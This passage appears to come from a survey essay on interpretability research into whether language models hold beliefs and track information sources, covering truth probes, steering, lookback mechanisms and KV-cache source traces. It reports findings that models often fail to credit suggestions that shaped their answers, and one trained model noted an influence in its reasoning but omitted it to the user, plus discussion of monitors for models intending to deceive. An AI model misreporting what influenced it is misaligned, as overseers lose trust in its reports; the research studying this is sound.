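When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the representation flipped as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, so the content alone did not cause the flips. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma than in the 27-billion version, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

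The researchers, including Murray Shanahan, interpret the flips as role-play rather than changes of belief. This fits the argument between the two copies well. To predict dialogue, a model has to represent what the current speaker will maintain, and that representation would flip with each turn. If so, the direction marks what counts as true for the current role, and it matches the facts only because a model's default role is a truthful assistant. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary question answering with Qwen2.5-7B, where a fixed probe's reading followed the answer that the model stuck to.

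These results count against the strongest version of the view that models have implicit beliefs, which holds that one direction always separates truth from falsehood. They don't show that the direction is useless or that the model no longer stores the facts. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, and they measured the model's state after the answer, so they couldn't test whether that state caused the answer.

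### Whether a role changes what the model marks as true

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different result with historical characters. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of people from past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but the character would have believed, such as that an ether carries light waves. They compared these with 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

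They built their probe from Marks and Tegmark's ordinary true and false statements, and rescaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also adapted two tests of the model's behaviour from research on implanted facts. In one, they had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false belief, to see whether the model would reason from it.

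Prompting made the models adopt a character's identity every time but barely changed the truth readings. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character changed the readings only slightly more. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. The comparison also included emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model endorse harmful views on many other subjects. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

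| Training | Rise in truth reading for the false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it concerns different claims. Its truth reading is for statements that deny or defend historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a broader set. But when Sturgeon and colleagues trained characters with the same method and amount of data as the misaligned models, the characters' truth readings still rose less than the misaligned models' did.

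A model can talk like Darwin without marking Darwin's mistakes as true, and it usually drops them when someone objects. After the simpler fine-tuning, the model stood by 65% of the claims that were both true and acceptable to the character, compared with 14% of the false ones. It was more likely to defend false claims with higher probe readings. It defended about 7% of those one standard deviation below the average reading and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 characters. This is some of the best evidence for implicit beliefs, because it connects an internal state with what the model does later and separates both from what the model says in character.

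The probe could still be detecting something close to truth, such as plausibility. Before the simpler fine-tuning taught the model to play the characters, their false beliefs already had an average reading of about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements. The fine-tuning raised that average by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that educated people once believed probably get a partly true reading whether or not the model accepts them.

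It isn't clear why role-play flipped the readings in one study and hardly moved them in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe to plain statements, while Lampinen and colleagues fitted theirs to an assistant's answers, which may have made it more sensitive to what the assistant was expected to say. The topics also differ. A model has read a great deal about how the world differs from Darwin's picture of it, but it may have much less information about whether it is conscious.

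### Truth or the likely answer

A more general challenge is that probes may detect which answer the model finds likely. In Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, an answer's basin is the set of all the texts a model could write that amount to that answer. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" belong to the same basin. The basin's mass is the total probability of those texts:

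m(answer) = Σ P(text | question), over all texts that give that answer

The hypothesis is that probes for correctness, safety and bias all detect this mass.

Models usually assign more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so the researchers looked for cases where a wrong answer was more probable. They trained one set of probes on pairs in which the model assigned more probability to the correct answer, and another set on pairs in which it assigned more to a wrong one. In both sets, they labeled the correct answer "correct". On the same new questions, the first set of probes picked correct answers more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, and the second set did so less often than the baseline. This happened in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets.

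The second set of probes had learned to reverse the models' preferences, like the man in Levinstein and Herrmann's example who bets against his uncle. If the models had a strong mark of truth separate from their preferences, the probes could have used it, since the labels were accurate.

Another test trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely answer in each pair as the positive example. This training gave the probes no information about correctness. On a set of school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the best probe trained on pairs of all kinds and 50% for the baseline.

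This is strong evidence that many "truth" probes read the model's own answer, which is also roughly what a belief probe should read. If a model mistakenly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, a good belief probe should report that the model believes Sydney is the capital. The result undermines the idea of a lie detector that is more accurate than the model's own answers. It does less to undermine the idea that models have beliefs, unless the likely answer changes with the role or the wording, as it did in the conversation about chakras. It also doesn't explain how a model comes to give most of its probability to the correct answer, which is what the dispute with the sceptics is about.

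*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction fitted to just fifty questions separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, well above a log-probability baseline. This is not enough to contradict the hypothesis, because the baseline measures the probability of one wording rather than the mass of a basin. Yu and colleagues also beat a log-probability baseline, using probes trained only to detect mass. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to compare a correctness direction with the mass itself.

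Another worry is that probes may track how familiar a statement is rather than whether it is true. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models true and false statements, statements about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They first trained probes with only the true statements labelled as true, then retrained them with the invented statements labelled as true as well. The retrained probes failed to recognise up to 32.7% of the true statements that the original probes had recognised. Labelling the fictional statements as true had a much smaller effect.

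Dies and colleagues describe these losses as beliefs that the model retracts, but the activations were the same both times and only the labels changed. The test shows that invented statements lie close to real ones in the models' activations, while fiction lies further away. This is a problem for using probes to catch fabrications, although people who had never heard of Norminsk might also take the sentence for a fact. The behavioural version of the test did change the models' input. When a prompt began with 100 invented statements, models stopped calling up to 36.3% of the true statements true.

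The same experiments help with the question of whether models have an internal signal of confidence, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny lies behind a model's "I'm not sure". Yu and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's answers are:

C = Σ m(answer)²

If one answer has probability 0.6, another 0.3 and a third 0.1, C is 0.46. If the model always gives the same answer, C is 1. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, a probe correctly predicted about 75% of the time which of two mathematics questions would get the more concentrated answers. *Not One Belief* describes work by Miao and Ungar that found the direction for accuracy to be nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the confidence a model states. So the model does have a signal of this kind, but the sceptics may be right that its words don't reflect it.

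### Reading truth and changing it

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that pushing a model's state along a truth direction found by a probe can be a poor test of whether the model uses that direction.

Suppose one number in a model's activations equals truth plus formality, and another equals formality alone. The best probe for truth subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves truth. But making the state "truer" requires raising only the first number. Pushing along the probe's direction would also lower the second, making the text less formal.

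Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions, given by

*w* ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for variation that has nothing to do with truth, as the probe in the example does. A very large λ removes this correction and leaves only Δμ.

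They tested three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters on two concepts, truthfulness and whether a review was positive. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. The best directions for steering were closer to Δμ. At the same level of disruption to unrelated text, the best truth probe shifted the models' preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. Across layers, models and both concepts, the best directions for steering were at least as close to Δμ as the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

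This result doesn't favour any of the three views, but it changes how to interpret other experiments. If editing a model along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use a representation of truth, and the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction. The effect of steering also depends on what the model already prefers. Yu and colleagues built a vector that pointed from wrong answers towards correct ones and added it to Gemma 3 4B. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

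### Reading what a statement says

Marking a statement as true is different from representing what would make it true. "Paris is the capital of France" and "37 + 15 = 52" could have the same mark, even though what would make them true is unrelated. The small network that cancels "France" against "Paris" has a mark of truth but represents nothing about countries except which answer goes with which. Conversely, a model processing a novel can represent who betrayed whom without marking any of it as true.

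Researchers have looked for representations of truth conditions by testing whether they can read a whole proposition from a model's activations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues used short texts about small worlds, such as a row of beakers whose contents change. To find out what each beaker contained at the end, they used a probe that compared the average activation over the words that first described the beaker with encodings of its possible states. Other texts, from an adventure game, concerned facts such as a key being in a chest.

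The propositional probes that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024 detect names and countries separately, so they also need a way to match each person to a country. Chalmers explains that this step relies on a "binding subspace", a small set of directions in which the vectors for two connected things have similar values. Given the sentence "Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru", the vector for "Greg" should match the vector for "Italy" in this subspace, but not the one for "Peru". The probes can then output LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

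*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) follows up this work with a different subspace. The subspace's position in the activations varies from text to text, but a simple shift largely lines the positions up. The paper also tests the method on texts that go against stereotypes. For example, if a nurse lives in Singapore, a chief executive lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female, the chief executive is the woman. A method that relied on which words usually occur together would choose the nurse, but the right pairing could be recovered from the new subspace. This counts against the view that models represent only such word associations.

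A monitor that lists only the active concepts would miss the difference between a model that intends to trick its user and a user who intends to trick the model, because both involve the same concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested one proposed basis for such a monitor, a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. They used sentences about events such as a doctor treating someone, and varied the word order and grammar so that neither could reveal who was acting on whom.

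In all three models, which had 12 or 27 billion parameters, linear probes on the whole residual stream identified who had which role almost perfectly. Probes on the part that is easiest to read as words did worse than probes on a random part of the same size. Pushing the state along a role direction in that part changed two of the models' answers about who had acted, but it affected how they assigned the roles no more than control pushes did. Removing the part damaged role assignment in only one model. The models thus represent who did what, but mostly outside the part of their activations that is easiest to read as words.

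These results support the view that models implicitly represent truth conditions in the modest sense, since the models track how the things in a text are related. A sceptic can still say that the relations come from the text, and none of the probes shows that a model represents the connection between its state for "Greg" and an actual person. Propositional probes also don't show whether the model accepts the propositions they read out. A probe would read out LivesIn(Greg, Italy) whether the sentence came from a passport, a novel or a known liar.

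## Whether a model keeps track of where information in its context came from

A model has to keep track of a claim's source to treat "Greg lives in Italy" differently when it comes from a passport than when it comes from a known liar. One of the three views predicts that a transformer will do this unreliably, another that it will do so only through surface cues, and the third that it will do so routinely because this helps it predict text. One way to study this is with stories whose characters know different things, since each character's beliefs come from what that character did or saw.

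### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories like this one. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the rules in the prompt, characters have beliefs only about what they did themselves or could see, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". If asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer".

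The main experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which seems to find this answer in five steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering label, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. Attention copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer". That position now holds "first character, first container" alongside "first drink".
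3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention copies their labels to the last position in the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.
4. At the last position, "first character, first container" forms a query. It matches the key at "beer", so attention brings back the label "first drink".
5. "First drink" then forms a new query, which also matches the position of "beer". This time attention brings back the word itself.

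Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits next to some information, and the other, the pointer, goes to a later position that may need that information. Because the query comes from the pointer and the key from the address, the two match. This arrangement is useful when the story comes before the question, since the model can label each drink with its character and container, then retrieve only the one it needs.

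The best evidence for the labels comes from a case where the model's answer was wrong for both stories. In the original story, the question was about Carla's cup, so the answer was "coffee", the second drink. In another version, Carla came first and filled the cup with tea, so the answer was the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last position from this version into the original. When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so by then that position held the word. It answered "beer" when they copied from layers 34 to 52. Beer is the first drink in the original story, as one would expect if those layers hold the label "first drink" and not yet a particular word.

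Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same label. Swapping the labels of the characters and containers had little effect on the answer, as expected if both change together. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink.

These results are hard to explain if the model relies only on which words usually occur together. But the labels still record a property of the text, the order in which things appear in it.

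### When Bob can see Carla

The researchers then added that Bob could observe Carla but Carla could not observe Bob. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla should still have no belief about the bottle.

The model forms a visibility label at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there and another goes to the question and answer positions, where a lookback uses it to retrieve information about the observed character. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer only up to about layer 23, and replacing those at the question and answer positions changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to replace both to change the answer, presumably because the two copies of the label no longer matched when only one was changed.

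Prakash and colleagues conjecture that the lookback fetches Carla's ordering label. If so, the model can retrieve "coffee", which it has stored with Carla, when asked about Bob and the cup. Stories with two characters don't establish what information is fetched. But the experiment shows that the model connects Bob's belief with a reason for him to have it, which is a simple form of provenance.

The experiments on this mechanism each used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The same mechanism appeared in a 405-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but smaller models often failed the task. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 31% of the questions correctly when the stories specified who could see whom. With three characters, all three larger models could answer when no character saw another, but none did so consistently when some could. This fits the prediction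 that tracking becomes unreliable as the number of sources grows.

### How a model reports the source of its own answer

A model's answer can come from the prompt or from its weights. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated what determines which source a model reports when asked. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question, let it answer, and then asked whether the source was "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge", meaning what it already knew. They instructed each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's knowledge.

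| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers started from 155 facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the painters of famous works. They tested two OLMo models and two Qwen models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and considered three hypotheses:

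- The model rereads the document and checks whether it supports the answer.
- The model compares the answer with its own knowledge. "Tokyo" is wrong, so it must have come from the document.
- The model reads a trace that it left in the KV cache while answering.

Such a trace is possible because the model processes the question after the document. The question's wording is the same in all four cases, but its key and value vectors can differ because attention has already brought in information from the document.

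To separate the hypotheses, the researchers edited the cache after the model answered but before asking it about the source. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so they could copy cache entries from one run to another without changing their positions. The results were the same for all four models.

| Change made after the answer | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
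| Remove the document that gives Tokyo as the capital | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that gives Paris as the capital | 0% |
| Copy in the question-and-answer cache from a run with the other source report | 100% |
| Copy in the question-and-answer cache from a run with the same source report | 0% |

After the researchers replaced the document, the models could quote the new one, but their source reports stayed the same. So the reports did not come from rereading the document. In the transplants, both runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", and the recipient kept its own document, but the report followed the transplanted cache every time. If the report had depended only on whether "Paris" is correct, the transplant would not have changed it. These results are strong evidence for a cached trace, though the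 document and the model's knowledge could both have helped to form it.

Results were similar when Wikipedia paragraphs replaced single sentences. Between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache, and at least 98.4% of "context" reports remained "context" after the document was removed or replaced.

Transplanting only the question's cache changed at least 75% of the reports in three of the models, while transplanting only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. In the larger OLMo model, the question's cache alone changed just 30% of reports in one direction. Most of the trace therefore seems to form before the model writes its answer. The model may already have chosen its answer by then, because the question part of the cache includes the position at which the model predicts the answer's first word.

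### Changing the trace directly

The researchers also looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace. For each layer of the two smaller models, they averaged the value vectors from runs with a supporting document and from runs with an irrelevant one, and took the difference:

*d* = mean(*V* with a supporting document) − mean(*V* with an irrelevant document)

They then added α*d* to each value vector in the question-and-answer cache to make the model report "context", or subtracted it to make the model report "knowledge". They fitted the directions *d* on some kinds of fact and tested them on others.

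When the document was irrelevant, setting α = 2 made both models report "context" every time. When the document was about Tokyo, setting α = 3 made both report "knowledge" every time. Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1% of reports. After these edits, the models could still repeat their answer and quote the document. A model could thus retrieve "Tokyo" from the document and still report that its answer had come from its own knowledge.

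Two or three times the normal difference is a large push. At α = 1, the change created a "context" report for only 43% of irrelevant documents in OLMo and 5% in Qwen. A further experiment avoided this problem by moving only natural amounts between runs. The researchers transplanted the whole cache again, but for each value vector they restored the component along the fitted direction *u* to what it had been in the recipient:

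*v*′ = *v*(donor) − (*v*(donor) · *u*)*u* + (*v*(recipient) · *u*)*u*

They made a similar correction to the keys. With both corrections, the transplant changed only 1.1% of reports in OLMo and none in Qwen. Copying only the components along the fitted directions changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen, although these directions accounted for only 12% to 16% of the squared difference between the runs' values and 25% to 36% of that between their keys. When they instead restored other components that accounted for a similar share of the difference, at least 94.7% of reports still followed the donor.

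The same directions also affected which source the models answered from. Here the researchers changed the values at α = 2 while the model read the question and wrote its answer. Pushing towards memory when the instructions favoured the document switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Pushing towards the document when the instructions favoured memory switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document, but at most 4.1% in the other cases.

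Models can also treat one source in the prompt differently from another. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, averaged over both orders of presentation. A model has to distinguish the two sources to do this, but it might need only a heading such as "Document" to tell them apart, as sceptics would expect.

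### Evidence that was available and evidence that was used

Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. In the first row of their table of documents, the document gives Paris as the capital, and the models report "context". But the models would have answered "Paris" anyway, because the researchers kept only facts that the models could recall without a helpful document. "Context" may therefore mean that the document supports the answer. The trace might even record something simpler, such as whether the document and the question both mention France.

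They tried to separate the two possibilities by keeping the document about Tokyo and changing the instructions, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. The difference between these runs also gave directions that could change the model's reports of where its answer came from. In Qwen, using these directions to edit only the answer's values removed every "context" report for the document about Tokyo but created one for only 2.5% of irrelevant documents. The runs differed in their answers as well as in the sources of those answers, so the test did not cleanly separate the two possibilities.

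The experiments also provide little evidence about how often models report their sources correctly, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs that began with the expected answer and the expected report. They excluded at most 8% of runs in most conditions, but nearly a fifth of the smaller OLMo model's runs with irrelevant documents, mainly because the model refused to answer. They also used only one wording of the source question and steered only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

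The steering experiments show that a trace can cause a report without making it accurate. When the researchers pushed the trace towards "knowledge" after a model had taken "Tokyo" from the document, the trace determined the model's report, which was false.

### Reading the source from a model's activations

If models keep information about the source of an answer, researchers may be able to read it without asking the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a training set in which each answer could have only one source. They first tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in. They did this for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

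The best probes reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.96 out of 1. This score gives equal weight to answers from memory and answers from the passage. Classifiers that used only the words of the passage scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains some of the result but not most of it.

Simple linear probes trained on these passages were also 92% to 99.6% accurate on two other collections of questions. But one collection had passages and the other didn't, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether there was a passage. A better test added irrelevant passages to questions that the model could answer from memory, and the probe still classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory. When the irrelevant passage contained the words of the answer, however, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's to 0.54, so the probes rely partly on matching words.

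When the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, the probe labeled the passage as the source 87.1% of the time. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect whether the model knows the fact. But nobody knows the right label in these cases, because the model may have read the answer, recalled it, or done both. The probe was also trained only on examples where the answer had a single source.

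Knowing the source is useful but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Brink and colleagues found that errors became up to 70% more likely when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of its memory, and about 30% more likely when it relied on memory instead of a passage it needed.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied documents that a model may already have seen in training. When a model's output agrees with such a document, the output alone can't show whether the model read it in its context or remembered it from training. They compared a model's activations with and without the document, and trained a classifier on the differences to tell documents that were probably in the training data from documents that probably weren't. The classifier's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods based on the probability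 the model assigned to the text.

Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this concerns the history of the document, not the source of a particular answer. The documents counted as seen were Wikipedia pages from before March 2017, and the unseen ones were from after February 2018, so the classifier may have picked up differences between older and newer pages. Matching the topics made little difference, but that doesn't rule out an effect of date. On another benchmark, the method did no better than chance.

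### Whether these states are explicit

Information about sources can clearly be decoded from the activations of some models. But Brink and colleagues changed nothing inside their models, so their probes don't show that the models use what the probes detect.

The ordering labels and the source trace meet the stricter standard of use. When researchers copied either one from one run to another, the model's output changed as the copied content would predict.

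An explicit representation must also be separable and shared by many later computations, and the evidence that the source trace meets these conditions is only partial. The trace is fairly separable, because changing it didn't stop the models from repeating their answers or quoting their documents. The same directions worked for different kinds of fact, but they were shown to affect only two later computations, the report and the choice of source. The directions are also separate for each layer and for the question and the answer, so Afendulev and colleagues don't claim to have found a single variable for the source. A better test of sharing would be to change the trace, tell the model that the document is a forgery, and see whether it still withdraws "Tokyo".

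The model uses the ordering labels in several steps of the lookup. Prakash and colleagues found the same kinds of steps when they tested the model on an existing collection of more varied stories, but there the labels occupied different directions in the activations. The model seems to use the same method in both settings but store the information in different formats. A truth maintenance system, by contrast, records all its reasons in one format and reads them with one procedure.

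### How accurate models' reports are

In the simplest kind of source report, a model only has to recall whether it or the user wrote something. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human memory test for this. The user gave six models either a pair of words or one word and a request to supply a second. The researchers then asked the models where the second word had come from.

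When asked about sources immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. They did worse on the user's words, and the smallest model fell to 48% in one condition, although a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored at least 94%. When the models had to go through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions, they did much worse, correctly identifying 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%.

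Without feedback, the models identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, so they were mostly biased towards crediting the user. One version of Gemma 3 credited the user with all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. With feedback, both figures were about 57%, so the bias disappeared but the models still made many errors. The models' confidence did not predict whether they were right. The conversation history included the earlier turns, so the models had the information they needed but failed to use it. These models are old and fairly small by the standards of late 2026, and the newest ones may do better.

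A harder question is whether a piece of information changed a model's answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the information. Suppose a user suggests an answer and the model gives it. The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gives the same answer at most once, the suggestion counts as influential. If it gives that answer at least three times, the suggestion counts as not influential. The researchers exclude cases where it gives that answer exactly twice. A suggestion that the model didn't follow also counts as not influential.

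The prompt asked each model to end with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues scored these lines by balanced accuracy:

½ × [P(credits it | influential) + P(does not credit it | not influential)]

A model that always credits the user, or never does, scores 0.5. Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions that included suggestions from users, and scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows some of these models and two smaller open models that the researchers later trained.

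| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
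| Qwen3-14B, before training | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

Nine of the eleven frontier models credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini usually credited them, but its statements were very weak evidence, because it said it had relied on the user almost as often when it hadn't (65%) as when it had (71%). Such a statement multiplies the odds that it really did by about 1.1, compared with about 2.4 for GPT-5.5 and 6.8 for the trained Qwen3-8B.

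A model that reports its sources poorly may still have information about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. But when the answer came from an answer key in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, it credited the key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer and in none of the others. The 92% figure is based on only 40 cases, and other models did badly on the same test, including GPT-5, which credited the key in none of the eight cases where it was influential.

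### Training a model to say what influenced it

Zhou and colleagues also trained four open models to make better reports. They measured whether the supplied information had influenced a model's own responses, corrected only the final line of each response, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected versions. The training used user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI.

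On a smaller test of 105 questions, Qwen3-8B credited none of the influential suggestions before training and 86% of them afterwards. It also wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that had made no difference, up from 1%. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

A model could get part of this gain by crediting the user whenever its answer matches the user's suggestion, because it would rarely have given the user's wrong answer without the suggestion. That rule fails when the user suggests "Paris" and the model would have answered "Paris" anyway. Among answers that matched the suggestion, the trained model's balanced accuracy was 0.77, up from 0.49. This is the best evidence that the model had learned to report something a user couldn't already see.

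Training the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning worked less well. Its acknowledgments scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50, no better than chance, in its answers to users. It often wrote in its reasoning that a suggestion was shaping its answer, then didn't mention this to the user.

The trained Qwen3-8B still made errors in 339 of 2,121 responses, about one in six. The researchers examined 50 cases where it had wrongly credited a source, and in 48 of them the model would have given the same answer without that source. As with the document that correctly gives Paris as the capital, the difficulty is distinguishing a source that supports an answer from one that caused it.

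The improvement also extended to users who claimed to be experts and to answers in a question's metadata, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt. Training a model only on users' suggestions lowered its score for reporting its use of search results from 0.72 to 0.53. When a prompt contained two conflicting sources, models trained on single sources scored between 0.75 and 0.79. These failures support the prediction that implicit tracking will be weaker when there are many sources or unfamiliar ones.

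Zhou and colleagues claim that training made the reports more accurate, not that the models can inspect their own processing. A model might learn that it usually needs help with obscure questions, and so credit the user whenever a question looks obscure. Its reports could then usually be right without depending on any trace of how it reached each answer. Transplanting the question-and-answer cache in one of the trained models, as Afendulev and colleagues did in models without this training, would help show whether its reports depend on such a trace.

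## Whether the weights record how a fact was learned

The source trace in the KV cache lasts only as long as the conversation. Any lasting record of how a model learned that Paris is the capital of France has to be in its weights. The way training changes the weights makes a full record unlikely.

In the simplest version of the training algorithm, each step computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(zₜ, θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of all the weights at step *t*, and zₜ is the text for that step. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that would increase the prediction error fastest, so the algorithm moves the weights a small distance the opposite way, with η setting the size of the step. At the end of training,

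final weights = initial weights − η Σ ∇L(zₜ, θₜ)

The total change in a weight during training doesn't show the separate changes that produced it. For example, if a weight has risen by 0.0006, two documents may have raised it by 0.0003 each, or one may have raised it by 0.001 and another lowered it by 0.0004. A truth maintenance system, by contrast, would add a new entry for each document and leave the old entries unchanged.

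The weights could still keep some traces of how a fact was learned. Training on a document changes billions of weights in a pattern specific to that document, so someone who has the document can look for signs of the pattern. Each update also depends on the weights at the time, so the order of training can affect the final weights. A model can also learn about sources from text that mentions them.

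### A trace of when

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model retains the order in which it learned things. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from its pre-training. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on one group after another. Finally, they asked the model about each string in wording that hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning, and averaged the activations for each group.

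The six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training when the researchers projected them onto a suitable plane. The researchers had chosen the main axis to separate the first group from the last, but nothing forced the four groups between them into order. An axis based on only the fifth and sixth groups also put the earlier four in order. Four runs with different strings gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction existed in the model before the fine-tuning.

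A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. In a version with only two groups, the researchers trained the model to report which stage a string came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on strings held out of this training. The model can therefore learn to use the trace, but there is no evidence yet that models use it without such training.

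When the researchers trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so a group's position doesn't show when the model first learned its facts. Training on one group for fifteen passes instead of five also moved it towards that end. The researchers later mixed all six groups and trained for another 30 passes, so that the model had trained on every group equally recently, but a probe could still distinguish the first group from the last 63% of the time. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained only a little of the effect.

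Even an exact date would identify a source only if different sources arrived at different times. If a model learned everything from Alice in March and everything from Bob in June, dates would be enough to find Alice's claims if she lost credibility. But developers usually shuffle pre-training text, so claims from both would be spread throughout pre-training. Dates could help more with later training, where developers add material in blocks. A model might use them to detect that someone had recently changed its beliefs.

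The trace also seems to reflect topics rather than individual documents. In another test, the researchers included every person in both training stages but asked different questions in each. Probes then identified which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and further training on mixed data removed even that signal.

### Learning more from a reliable source

A fact's source could instead matter while the fact is being learned. A reader who distrusts a newspaper may take in less of what it prints, and later forget where each claim came from. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that language models can do something similar.

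They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions and question-answer pairs. Each definition linked a random string to a famous person and included one of two tags, which were also random strings. If a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, a separate question about what xyz did would have the answer "Queen". If a definition with the unreliable tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers to questions about abc would never fit Socrates.

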